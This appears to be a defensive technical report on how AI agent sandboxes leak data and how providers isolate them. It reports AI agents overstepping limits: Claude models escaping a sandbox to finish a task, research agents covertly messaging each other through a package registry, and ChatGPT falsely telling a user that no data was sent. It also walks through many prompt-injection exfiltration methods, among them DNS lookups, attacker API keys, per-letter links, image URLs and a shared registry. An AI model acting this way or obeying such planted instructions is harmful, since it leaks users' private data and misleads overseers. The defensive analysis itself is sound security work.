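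Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from ChatGPT's sandbox, but domain name lookups still worked. To demonstrate the gap, Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results, described symptoms and received an assessment. Meanwhile, code in the sandbox used the lookups to send the patient's name and the assessment to Check Point's server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the sandbox couldn't send data out, so it did not recognize the lookups as a transfer.

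DNS lookups are a slow way to move data. A domain name can have at most 253 characters and is not case-sensitive, so each lookup can carry roughly 140 bytes. A 30 MB file would take more than 200,000 lookups, but a 1,400-character medical assessment would take about ten. Since the model can summarize a long document before the code sends it, an attacker may not need a faster channel.

Replies to the lookups could also carry commands into the sandbox, so Check Point could control it from outside. Those commands and their results never passed through the conversation, so the model could not refuse them and the user could not see them.

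Check Point started the attack with a prompt that the user pastes into ChatGPT, perhaps because a website promises that it unlocks paid features. The personal doctor GPT didn't require the user to paste anything, because the builder had put the instructions in the GPT itself. OpenAI doesn't let builders see users' conversations, but the flaw gave a malicious builder access to them. A poisoned document could presumably have delivered the same instructions, though Check Point did not demonstrate that.

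OpenAI replied that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published.

*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reported that code running in the sandbox mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, could send data out through domain name (DNS) lookups. Amazon's documentation now says that the mode has "limited external network access" and can perform these lookups, according to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. The warning helps customers decide what to put in the sandbox, but it does not stop code from sending data out this way.

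The remedy is to check lookups against the same list of approved names as connections, or to block them altogether. This rarely interferes with a program's work, since a program seldom needs the address of a site it may not contact. But it is easy to get wrong. Vercel lets customers approve ranges of numerical addresses instead of names, and its *Sandbox firewall* warns that a policy with only such ranges leaves lookups unrestricted, even if every approved address is on a private network.

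### An approved address that accepts anyone's uploads

PromptArmor sent the file to an address on Cowork's approved list, so it did not need a hidden channel. Rehberger had found the problem about three months earlier in Claude's chat product. The default network setting there, called "Package managers only", allowed more than software downloads. The first address on its list was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude. Network access was on by default on certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

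The API lets customers store files of up to 30 MB each. All customers send files to the same web address, and the key in each request determines whose account receives the file. The network filter checked the address but not the key. Rehberger's planted instructions supplied the attacker's key, and code in the sandbox uploaded the user's conversation to the attacker's account. Claude often refused to follow the instructions, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious, until Rehberger surrounded the request with harmless code.

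Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25, 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later Anthropic said such reports were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. Rehberger had proposed fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it when Cowork came out.

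Anthropic later adopted much the same idea for Cowork. InfoQ (2026) reports that the virtual machine now contains a proxy, a program that relays network requests, which accepts only the session token issued to that machine. A request with an attacker's key fails even though the address is still approved. Code that becomes root in the virtual machine, as Accomplish AI's agent did, might be able to tamper with the proxy, while a filter on the host would be harder to reach.

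Restricting accounts is harder on other companies' services. In November 2025, Willison noted that the approved list in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Google could remove that site with little effect on users. But Pearl's attacks on NemoClaw used trusted tools such as GitHub and npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*. Blocking GitHub would make a programming assistant much less useful.

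To tell one GitHub account from another, a filter has to read requests that are normally encrypted. Cloudflare (2026) and Vercel make this possible by having each sandbox trust a certificate authority created only for that sandbox. The filter can then decrypt the traffic, inspect it and re-encrypt it. The operator can read any traffic that the filter decrypts, and some programs fail until someone configures them to accept the new authority. Account restrictions also block some legitimate work, such as testing a program with a second API key.

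### A certificate that makes an approved server call the attacker

Even a carefully chosen list can fail if the filter doesn't detect what an approved connection causes. According to Smalley, AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox in which code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. A certificate is a file that a computer presents to prove its identity, and it can include web addresses that help the recipient check it. AIR's certificate caused the approved server to send a request to the attacker's server, so data could leave without the sandbox itself contacting the attacker.

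Vercel's filter was not designed to detect this. According to Vercel's documentation, the filter reads the site's name from the unencrypted start of an ordinary approved connection and passes the rest along without decrypting it. Vercel also acknowledges a related gap called domain fronting, in which code gives an approved name at the start and then requests a different site inside the encrypted part. This works if both sites are on the same infrastructure and its operator doesn't reject the mismatch. Decrypting every connection would let the filter catch domain fronting, and might also stop AIR's attack if the filter then didn't pass the certificate on.

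Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, called the leak "very hard" to patch. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, since the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. Two months earlier, Tuttle (2026) had warned on Vercel's own blog, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, that untrusted code needs only one network path that the security model does not cover.

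Filters can also fail because of simple bugs. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a program for restricting what code can reach, did not properly enforce its network restriction when the user approved no sites, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Someone who wanted the strictest setting could therefore have ended up with a much looser one. A later version fixed the bug. On Vercel, an empty list of approved sites blocks everything, which is safer.

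Nobody can list all such flaws in advance, but a designer can limit how many connections they affect. A sandbox should start with no network access and gain only what its task requires. Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, so the customer has to choose a stricter policy. Tuttle points out that many jobs, such as copying a code repository, installing a library or querying a database, are impractical with no network access.

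As a compromise, Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox install its libraries during a trusted setup, then cutting off its network access before the untrusted code runs. If the model needs another library partway through, it has to do without it or get permission to reconnect. For charting a spreadsheet, this restriction makes almost no difference if the image already contains the plotting libraries.

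### Web pages and images

Files in a sandbox with no network access can still leak through requests sent from outside it. Many assistants have a tool for opening web pages that runs outside the sandbox. If the model has read a file, it can copy text from the file into a web address, and the server's owner receives that text when the tool opens the address. An image in a reply can leak text in the same way, because the user's app normally requests the image from whatever address the reply gives, often without a click. Neither request passes through the sandbox's firewall, so the provider has to treat both as ways for data to leave the sandbox.

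Anthropic tried to prevent such leaks by blocking Claude's fetch tool from opening addresses that Claude had made up. The tool could open addresses from other sources, such as the user's messages, search results and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used those links to get around the restriction. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and a message that told visiting AI assistants to spell out their user's name. Each link that Claude followed revealed one letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

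Anthropic said it had already identified the vulnerability, so it paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This limits Claude's research, since people often find what they need two or three links away from a search result. ChatGPT's tool for downloading files has a similar restriction, and Willison could not get it to open an address that the model had composed. Another of ChatGPT's web tools let a short composed address through, but a filter blocked a longer one containing earlier prompts from the conversation.

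Superhuman, an email application, allowed images only from a short list of sites, but the list included the address of Google Forms, which can record data sent as part of a web address. Instructions planted in one email led Superhuman's assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened the email, images in it could leak download links for the user's files. When a researcher reported that Google's Antigravity leaked data through images, Google called it intended behavior.

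Blocking outside images would stop this type of leak, but users would lose the logos, maps and photographs that make some replies useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting in which users lose more, because it limits many of the tools that connect ChatGPT to the web or other services. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, but the copies may be out of date.

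Planted instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", though OpenAI adds that the impact could grow. Willison welcomed the mode but reasonably concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

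### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the best-known account of when attackers can steal data from an agent. Theft is easy when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Models can't reliably identify the source of an instruction, so Willison argues that the only dependable protection is to remove at least one of the three. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks is not enough, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

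| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as a personal doctor | Lab results and the patient's name | The GPT's own instructions | Name lookups |
| Claude chat, October 2025 | The user's last conversation | A document to summarize | Uploads to any Anthropic account |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Loan estimates | A skill in a Word file | Uploads to any Anthropic account |
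| Vercel Sandbox, October 2026 | Anything the agent can read | None, if the agent goes rogue | A request from an approved server |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Other emails | One email | An image address |

The ChatGPT case fits only if untrusted content includes the assistant's own instructions. Most users would not think of those instructions as untrusted, since a custom GPT looks like part of the product.

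In several of these cases, the provider had tried to stop data from leaving the sandbox but had missed a route. OpenAI's sandbox had no ordinary internet access, and Cowork's could reach only a short list of sites. A designer who applied Willison's test to either product might have concluded that it met only two of the three conditions and was safe. The test is sound, but applying it correctly requires knowing every route by which data can leave.

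The Vercel case also shows that data can leak without untrusted content. AIR was concerned about an agent going rogue, which requires no outside instructions. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and the agent that published passwords in Irregular's test had not read any planted text. The trifecta still describes how an attacker steals data through a model, but these cases mean that removing untrusted content protects against fewer leaks than removing the agent's ability to send data out.

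Keeping untrusted content away is also difficult. After researchers at Zenity Labs stole a login token by sending a support ticket, Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, told users to connect only to services with trusted content. But support desks and email inboxes exist to receive messages from strangers. Removing the private data is no easier, because an assistant that can't read a spreadsheet can't chart it. Willison therefore considers the route for sending data out the easiest condition to remove, and the network rules above do limit the assistant less than removing either of the others would.

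### Asking users to watch the agent

When Anthropic gave Claude a sandbox with network access in September 2025, it warned that hidden instructions could make Claude leak data. It recommended that users "monitor Claude while using the feature" and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker's Playground* (Underhill, 2025) quotes Willison's objection that this advice was "unfairly outsourcing the problem" to users. Anthropic later told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection and to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files. PromptArmor noted that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organize their desktops, where many people keep sensitive files.

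Anthropic has a case for warning users, since those who know the risk can keep tax returns out of the folder. But it is too much to expect users to prevent theft by monitoring. The victim in PromptArmor's example would have had to expand a log entry, read the command, and notice that the key in it belonged to someone else. The patient in Check Point's demonstration had no visible sign of the theft and got a false answer when asking directly.

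Anthropic's evidence from August 2026 also suggests that people are poor monitors. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request partway through a session, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's auto mode, which decides which actions to allow without asking the user each time, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. The testers were developers who saw an explicit request, so an ordinary Cowork user who sees no request would probably do worse.

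Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts, spread across 72 scenarios, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is a large improvement on the models that Rehberger and PromptArmor successfully attacked. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4 percent. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the test only shows that the rate is probably below about 4 percent. Neither estimate covers attackers who study auto mode and design new attacks against it.

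Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions include downloading some files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends out everything it can read. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch it. If the sandbox had already lost network access, the download would fail.

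## When sandboxes share storage or services

A sandbox with no route to the internet can still pass data to another user if their sandboxes share a folder or an internal service. Letting users read everything in a sandbox is safe if it serves one person and one task, because the private data inside is then their own. Several products have not met that condition, sometimes by design.

### One container for all of a user's GPTs

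When OpenAI launched custom GPTs in November 2023, each ChatGPT user had a single container, and every GPT the user opened ran its code there. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI the same month and later described it in *ChatGPT*, an Embrace The Red post about the lack of isolation between GPTs. Rehberger created a file in an ordinary chat and asked for the container's network name, then opened an unrelated GPT and checked for both. The name was the same, the file was there, and the second GPT could overwrite it.

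All the files were in one user's container, so a check on who owned the container would have found nothing wrong. But a GPT also follows its builder's instructions. Someone might upload a spreadsheet of personal finances to ChatGPT and try a stranger's GPT a few minutes later. If the stranger had told the GPT to look for spreadsheets and connected it to an outside service, the GPT could have sent the contents there.

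Builders' files were exposed too. As soon as a GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied its knowledge files into the shared folder, where the user's other GPTs could read them. A public GPT might therefore read documents from a company's private GPT, which no outsider could open, if an employee used both in the same hour. One GPT could also overwrite a file that the next one would read. If the changed file contained instructions, it would have been an indirect prompt injection delivered through the user's own sandbox.

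OpenAI confirmed the problem but did not answer later questions about it, so Rehberger published after more than 90 days. Users could do little in the meantime, because a command that had once reset the container no longer worked and nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly when a container would expire. OpenAI's first visible change was to turn Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. It fixed the flaw in May 2024. The fix separated GPTs from each other, but users could still ask a GPT for its own knowledge files, and the CISPA team was still able to download them.

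### Notes in a package registry

On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research published work by Alexey Bukhteyev on containers from different ChatGPT accounts. These containers could not contact each other, but they could all reach one internal package registry, like the one Willison had found in January. The container Willison explored had a network setting whose name suggested that it allowed only packages. Other variables showed that the registry ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

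Such a registry keeps copies of the libraries it has fetched and can attach small labels, called properties, to each copy. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, reports that the credentials in the containers allowed code to set these labels as well as read them. Code in one account's container could attach text to a library, and code in another account's container could look up the same library and read the text. Longer messages had to be sent in pieces. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point calling the result a "shared clipboard".

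Check Point probably used the same kind of "reader" account that Willison found. If so, the name was wrong, and anyone who judged the risk by it would have missed the channel.

The disclosure assumption covers replies from services that the sandbox can reach. If a service is shared, designers also have to assume that its other users can read anything a sandbox can write to it. Those users don't need a software bug to do so. OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in its research environment, which is separate from ChatGPT, describes AI agents that left each other notes in a package registry just by using the login they had all been given.

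### From the registry to a mailbox

The ability to pass messages between two containers is of little use to an attacker until something in the victim's session writes one, so Check Point combined the registry with prompt injection. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the planted instruction could arrive in a prompt the victim pasted, a shared conversation the victim opened, or the hidden configuration of a custom GPT.

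In the demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT and sent an ordinary message unrelated to Gmail. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, read a command that the attacker had left in the registry, retrieved the requested email from the victim's mailbox and put the result in the registry. The attacker used a different ChatGPT account to collect it. ChatGPT never asked for approval. The victim saw a normal answer and, after the mailbox search, a small label reading "Talked to Gmail".

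The email had never been in the sandbox before the attack. In the list of tools that Willison got from ChatGPT in January, the Gmail tools are separate from the container and can only read mail. But the model can use both, so it can read a message and then pass the text to a program in the container. A list of the files in the sandbox would therefore have left out much of what could leak through the registry. Divya writes that Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and chat history were potentially exposed in the same way, though the demonstration covered only Gmail.

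ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT named by the security company Radware, also took data from a connected Gmail account, but sent it to a server the attacker controlled. A strict list of approved destinations can stop that kind of transfer, but it would not have stopped Check Point's attack, because the registry was an approved destination and belonged to OpenAI.

eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. It would probably have helped here, since a request to search Gmail looks odd in a conversation about something else. But most of the testers in Anthropic's permission study approved a command that was clearly dangerous, so it would be unwise to rely on this setting alone.

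OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the registry, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. Removing the registry is a better fix than trying to detect suspicious labels, because an attacker could encode them. It protects ChatGPT only as long as OpenAI doesn't give accounts another shared service they can write to. Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have the same design.

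### Sharing a conversation and sharing a computer

People can also share a sandbox on purpose. On Manus, an invited collaborator can reach the whole sandbox through the assistant, while the recipient of a shared task cannot. This division is sensible if users understand it. Before sharing a task, they need to check the conversation and the outputs, because the recipient will see, for example, any password the assistant printed while fixing a script. They need to check the whole sandbox before inviting a collaborator, which is much harder because most people don't know what an assistant has saved there.

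Manus turns off connectors, its links to outside services such as email, when collaboration starts, so a collaborator can't have the assistant search the owner's inbox. But this presumably doesn't remove messages the assistant already saved to a file or a token the owner uploaded for the task. Manus advises starting a new task, copying over only what the collaborator needs, and inviting the collaborator there. This is better than cleaning up the old sandbox because the owner only has to choose which files to copy, instead of finding every sensitive one.

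Sharing can also harm the recipient. In one version of Check Point's attack, the victim opened a shared conversation that already contained the instruction. Manus's division protects the owner's sandbox from a recipient but does not address this risk. An assistant that lets people continue someone else's conversation should treat the earlier messages as untrusted content.

### Who decides which sandbox a request reaches

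The simple fix for shared containers is to give each session its own sandbox, which most current developer services can do. The developer's application still has to send each user to the right sandbox.

*Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service that gives each session a dedicated microVM, then shuts it down and clears its memory when the session ends. But AWS does not enforce which user belongs to which session. The builder's application supplies a session ID with each request, and requests with the same ID go to the same microVM. If a bug gives two customers the same ID, they share a microVM, even though it is still isolated from other sessions. File permissions may not separate the two customers either. On the persistent storage that builders can add, AWS stores file permissions but does not enforce them within the session, because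 the agent is the microVM's only user.

AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* tells builders to generate an ID "for each user or conversation". An ID for each conversation is safer, because one ID per user would put a malicious document from Monday's task on the same machine as Tuesday's tax return. GPTs in ChatGPT similarly shared a single container.

Anthropic's code tool for developers starts a new container for each request unless the application passes back an earlier container's ID. This is a good default because developers who forget to manage containers still get separate ones. OpenAI's Code Interpreter can reuse an active container that the model used earlier in the same context. It also lets developers create a container and specify its ID in each request. A developer who used the same container ID for every customer would recreate the flaw that OpenAI fixed in 2024.

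The application should also check any session ID that comes from the user. If it accepts whatever ID the browser sends, a user who learns someone else's ID can enter that person's sandbox. AWS similarly advises builders to derive user IDs from the verified login.

### What remains after a sandbox ends

A short lifetime limits how much data builds up in a sandbox and how long a misdirected request or a late injection can reach it. The services differ in how long they wait before ending a sandbox and in what they keep.

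| Service | What gets its own sandbox | When the sandbox ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Code Interpreter, for developers | A container, which several requests can reuse | After 20 minutes without use | A record of the container's metadata |
| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes for agents | Each session | Possibly after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Published output files |
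| AgentCore Runtime | Each session ID | After 15 idle minutes or 8 hours, by default | Session storage, if the builder turned it on |
| Manus | Each task | Possibly after 7 days asleep, or 21 on the Pro plan | Uploads, outputs and important project files |

When a Manus sandbox expires, the user loses only temporary files and intermediate code. If the user reopens the task, Manus creates a new sandbox and restores the uploaded attachments and finished files. This lets someone return to a half-built website after a month, but a user who uploaded a contract can't rely on the sandbox's expiry to delete it.

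Idle limits are also less strict than they look. In OpenAI's Code Interpreter, any operation on a container, even looking up its details, restarts the 20-minute idle timer. An application that checks every ten minutes whether a container still exists will therefore keep it alive. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes receive keep-alive signals between the user's messages, so a session can outlast the conversation by some time.

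It is better to delete a session when its task is done than to wait for it to expire, as OpenAI recommends. But a deletion request can fail while the sandbox is still finishing its work, and closing the connection does not cancel the task, so the application has to retry and confirm that the deletion went through. Copies outside the sandbox need their own deletion date. AWS, for instance, destroys the microVM behind its code interpreter when a session ends but lists a 30-day retention period for session data.

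### Registries and other internal services

Separate, short-lived sandboxes would not have prevented Check Point's attack, because the notes were in the registry. The simplest remedy was to give the containers a login that could only download packages. A provider should test this from inside a sandbox with the real login, because the account may have more permissions than its name or intended purpose suggests. The test has to cover uploads, as well as labels, comments and any other feature that stores text.

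Even a truly read-only login may leave a narrow channel between customers. AppSec Day Israel (2026), a security conference, announced a talk on ChatGPT in which the speakers sent signals between customers through a shared package service's visible limits on logins. One customer's activity changed how the service responded to another, which was enough to carry a message. Such signals are too slow for copying a mailbox but fast enough to leak a credential. If each one carried a single yes or no and took a minute, sending a 40-character password would take more than five hours.

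Separate registries remove both kinds of channel, as long as they don't depend on another shared system that sandboxes can influence. They cost more to run, but a company that runs agents for a few dozen business customers could manage one for each. That is hardly practical for a consumer product with many millions of users.

For a large consumer product, it is more realistic to do without a registry while the model's code runs. Anthropic's code tool for developers has no internet access and can't download packages, so Claude can use only the libraries already in the container. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can install a list of packages before the agent starts. Both approaches are less flexible than ChatGPT's registry, which let a user ask for an obscure library halfway through a task. For making charts and editing documents, that flexibility is probably not worth a connection between accounts.

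OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting a shared service is less reliable than removing it. In early July, OpenAI took the shared login away from new research workloads and limited the requests agents could make to the registry. Within days, agents had found another way to leave notes there. OpenAI has since said it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services such sandboxes can still reach. Those agents were unusually capable and ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so an ordinary ChatGPT session would be less likely to find such a route by itself. A human attacker could still look for one and include it in an injected instruction.

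A provider needs an inventory of everything a sandbox can reach, because it can't separate or restrict a service it has forgotten about. The inventory should include package registries, name servers, caches, log collectors, shared storage and the services behind the assistant's other tools. For each one, the provider needs to know what a sandbox can write, who else can read it, and whether one customer's activity changes what another sees. The best check is to write something from one account and look for it from another, as Check Point did.

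Some internal services pass that check easily. Every AgentCore microVM runs its own management server, which code inside the microVM can reach and which can provide a command shell. AWS warns builders to limit access to this server because an agent could use it to disrupt its own session. But the server cannot access other sessions, so nobody else would see a note left there.

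## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent that draws charts can work without credentials, but one that fixes bugs in a company's software has to download private code and send changes back. The site hosting the code accepts those requests only with a valid credential. If the operator puts that credential in the sandbox, every program there can read it.

A credential broker lets the agent use a credential without holding it. The broker runs outside the sandbox and attaches the credential to requests it approves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use a broker for other companies' services where possible. OpenAI also warns that a secrets manager, an encrypted store for passwords, is not a substitute. If the operator copies a password from the store into the sandbox, the agent's code can read it.

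### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent needs the list of open bug reports for a private repository on GitHub.

1. The agent runs a program in the sandbox that asks GitHub for the list. GitHub's own command-line tool won't start without a token, so the agent gives it a fake one. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, uses the word "dummy" for agents on Google's Gemini API.
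2. The request leaves the sandbox without a real credential, and the network sends it to the broker.
3. The broker checks which session the request came from, where it is going and what it would do there.
4. If the rules allow the request, the broker replaces the fake token with the real one and forwards the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
5. GitHub sends the list to the broker, which passes it to the sandbox.

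An operator that controls the sandbox's network can redirect a program's traffic through the broker even if the program ignores the usual proxy settings. Some programs do ignore them, according to LangChain, which sells a broker for its own sandboxes. The broker has to decrypt requests to add anything to them, and it does this in the same way as the network filters that check accounts.

To check the session, the broker needs to tell sandboxes apart. A broker on the host machine can identify which virtual machine opened each connection. Other brokers require a token from the sandbox. Code inside the sandbox can read that token, so it should be useless outside that sandbox. On OpenAI's agent service, for instance, one key remains readable in the sandbox, but it only permits connecting a sandbox to the service.

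Pluto Security tested this kind of protection on Anthropic's hosted agents in April 2026. In the environment variables, it found a network proxy token that was valid for four hours. A field in the token suggested that it was not tied to one container, but the proxy refused it when the researchers tried it from another. Kloster had worried that a similar token from Claude's chat product could be reused, but had not tested this. Pluto Security's result weakens that concern, though the two products may not apply the same checks. The token also revealed every address the sandbox could contact, which would help an attacker choose where to send stolen data.

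What the agent can do with the credential depends on which operations the check allows. In NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, the proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub's API but refuses a request to add a file. Vercel lets developers set rules based on a request's path, method (whether it reads or changes something) and other details. One of its examples adds a key to one type of request to one part of a site and rejects all other requests.

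Developers have to add the rejection in Vercel's example as a separate rule. Without it, a request that matches no rule still reaches the site but doesn't get the credential. Such a request can still do harm if it carries an attacker's own key, as in the attack on Claude Cowork. When a rule matches, the firewall replaces any key the request carried, so an upload would go to the customer's account instead of the attacker's.

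Many brokers check less than this. E2B, another sandbox company, attaches the credential based only on the request's destination, so any process in the sandbox that contacts the right site can use it, including a browser and any web page the browser opens. E2B recommends running code that shouldn't have this access in a separate sandbox.

Some rules depend on facts that the sandbox company doesn't know, such as which of the developer's customers the agent is working for. Vercel can forward requests to the developer's own proxy along with a signed token that identifies the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes handlers that run outside the sandbox and hold the secrets. Both approaches let a developer apply a different policy to each sandbox, but the developer has to write the checks correctly.

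Brokers work best with web services that accept a key in each request. Vercel's broker can't add credentials to connections to Postgres, a common type of database, and ignores any rule for doing so. Programs that use SSH, a standard way to log in to other machines, prove their identity by signing data with a private key. According to Docker's *Credentials*, code in its sandboxes can request a signature from a helper on the host but can't read or copy the key.

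### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running developers' agents on its own infrastructure. According to Anthropic, in the early single-container version, a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, where the credentials were. An attacker with the stolen tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign them work.

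Narrower tokens would have limited the damage. Anthropic considered them insufficient because a narrow token is safe only if Claude can't find a harmful use for it, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve. The objection is reasonable, but an agent can also look for harmful uses of brokered credentials, so Tuttle recommends giving those as few permissions as possible too.

When Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, it also stored the session record separately, so code in the sandbox can't rewrite the history of what it did. The change also cut the median wait for the first part of a response by about 60 percent, because Claude can start answering before a container exists. Better isolation usually makes a service slower.

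The developer supplies an access token for each repository. Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start, and sets up Git so that the agent can later send changes back. Anthropic's April 2026 article describes wiring the token into the sandbox's Git settings, which could mean that code in the sandbox can read it. *Managed Agents*, a reference file that explains the service to coding assistants, clarifies that the token never enters the container and that a proxy run by Anthropic adds it to requests after they leave.

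For other services, the developer stores credentials in a vault. When Claude uses a connected tool, such as a company's Slack, it calls a proxy with a token for the session. The proxy gets the credential from the vault and uses it to contact the service. The harness doesn't receive the credential either, so a flaw in the harness wouldn't directly expose it. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each credential works with one server address, and Anthropic's API never returns the secret after the developer stores it. If the developer replaces a credential, the change also applies to sessions that are already running.

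In June 2026 Anthropic extended vaults to command-line tools, which usually read a key from an environment variable. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the variable in the sandbox holds a placeholder, and Anthropic substitutes the real key at the network boundary when a request goes to a site the developer has approved.

Anthropic's *Credentials* describes a limited mode, in which the developer lists up to 16 hosts that may receive the key. In the unrestricted mode, any site the sandbox can reach may receive it. If the sandbox also has full internet access, an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and Anthropic's network would replace it with the real key on the way. Pluto Security found in April that full internet access was the default for new environments.

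A developer can also choose whether Anthropic replaces the placeholder in a request's headers, where keys normally go, or in its body, where the content goes. Replacement in the body is risky even with an approved site. An agent could save a page of notes containing the placeholder, and the service would receive the key in its place. The agent could then read the page back into the sandbox, or a stranger could read it if the page were public. Turning on replacement in the body is safer only for services that require the key there and don't store or repeat what they receive.

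Pluto Security confirmed that secrets in the vault did not appear in the sandbox. It called this the platform's strongest security property, but noted that the vault does not protect a token that a developer puts in a file or an ordinary environment variable.

A vault also has to give each credential to the right session. Anthropic warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use any vault in it when starting a session. A developer's application chooses the vault, so a bug that selects the wrong one would let one customer's agent act with another customer's login. This would expose the other customer's data, even though the login would remain secret. In a separate account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic reports that the established isolation software held up across its products, while the proxy it had built itself failed. That is a reason for caution with brokers, which are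 usually custom software too and hold many credentials in one place.

### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project's maintainers describe a job in plain language, such as sorting new bug reports, and have an AI agent do it on a build runner. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes the security design. Its threat model assumes the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels, and misuse the channels it has. This is more cautious than assuming a well-behaved agent will occasionally be fooled, and it means the defenses don't depend on why an agent misbehaves.

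On an ordinary runner, the parts of a job share files, variables and network access. GitHub considers this an advantage for conventional automation because it makes programs fast and easy to combine. A conventional job follows steps the maintainers wrote beforehand, but an agent decides what to do while it is running, often after reading text from strangers. The same sharing could therefore give those strangers access to every credential in the job. The "Comment and Control" attacks exploited this sharing to read variables from processes running beside the agent.

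GitHub therefore puts the agent in a container without secrets. A separate gateway holds the logins for connected tools, and a firewall limits access to the internet. A third container holds the credential for the agent's own model, such as Claude or Copilot, and forwards the agent's requests. Google's coding agent had posted a key of this kind in a public comment. An agent in GitHub's design could not do that without first breaking into another container.

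File access is less strict. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and many other programs. To avoid reinstalling them all in the agent's container, GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can therefore read anything that GitHub didn't think to cover. Roy's growing list of forbidden commands had the same weakness. Starting with an empty file system and adding what the job needs would be safer, though GitHub is right that it would take more work and require access to more sites.

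An agent without secrets can still fill a project with useless comments or post harmful links. While it runs, the agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, which go into a buffer. After the agent stops, ordinary programs check each proposal:

- whether the maintainers allowed that type of change
- whether the agent has exceeded a limit, such as three proposed code changes in one run
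- whether the text contains secrets, web addresses or other unwanted content

These programs are not language models, so planted instructions can't get them to make an exception. They can still miss disguised text, as GitHub's scanner for Copilot did when it let an encoded token through. In this design the scanner is a backup, since the agent should have no token to encode. GitHub also logs the agent's network traffic, model requests and tool use so that maintainers can work out afterwards what happened.

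### Secrets during setup, and short-lived tokens

Some jobs need a credential only at the beginning. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, these jobs run in a separate setup phase. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the developer's scripts can use secrets and the internet during setup to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access unless the developer enables it. Ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task, so the agent can still read a key that the developer entered as a variable instead of a secret.

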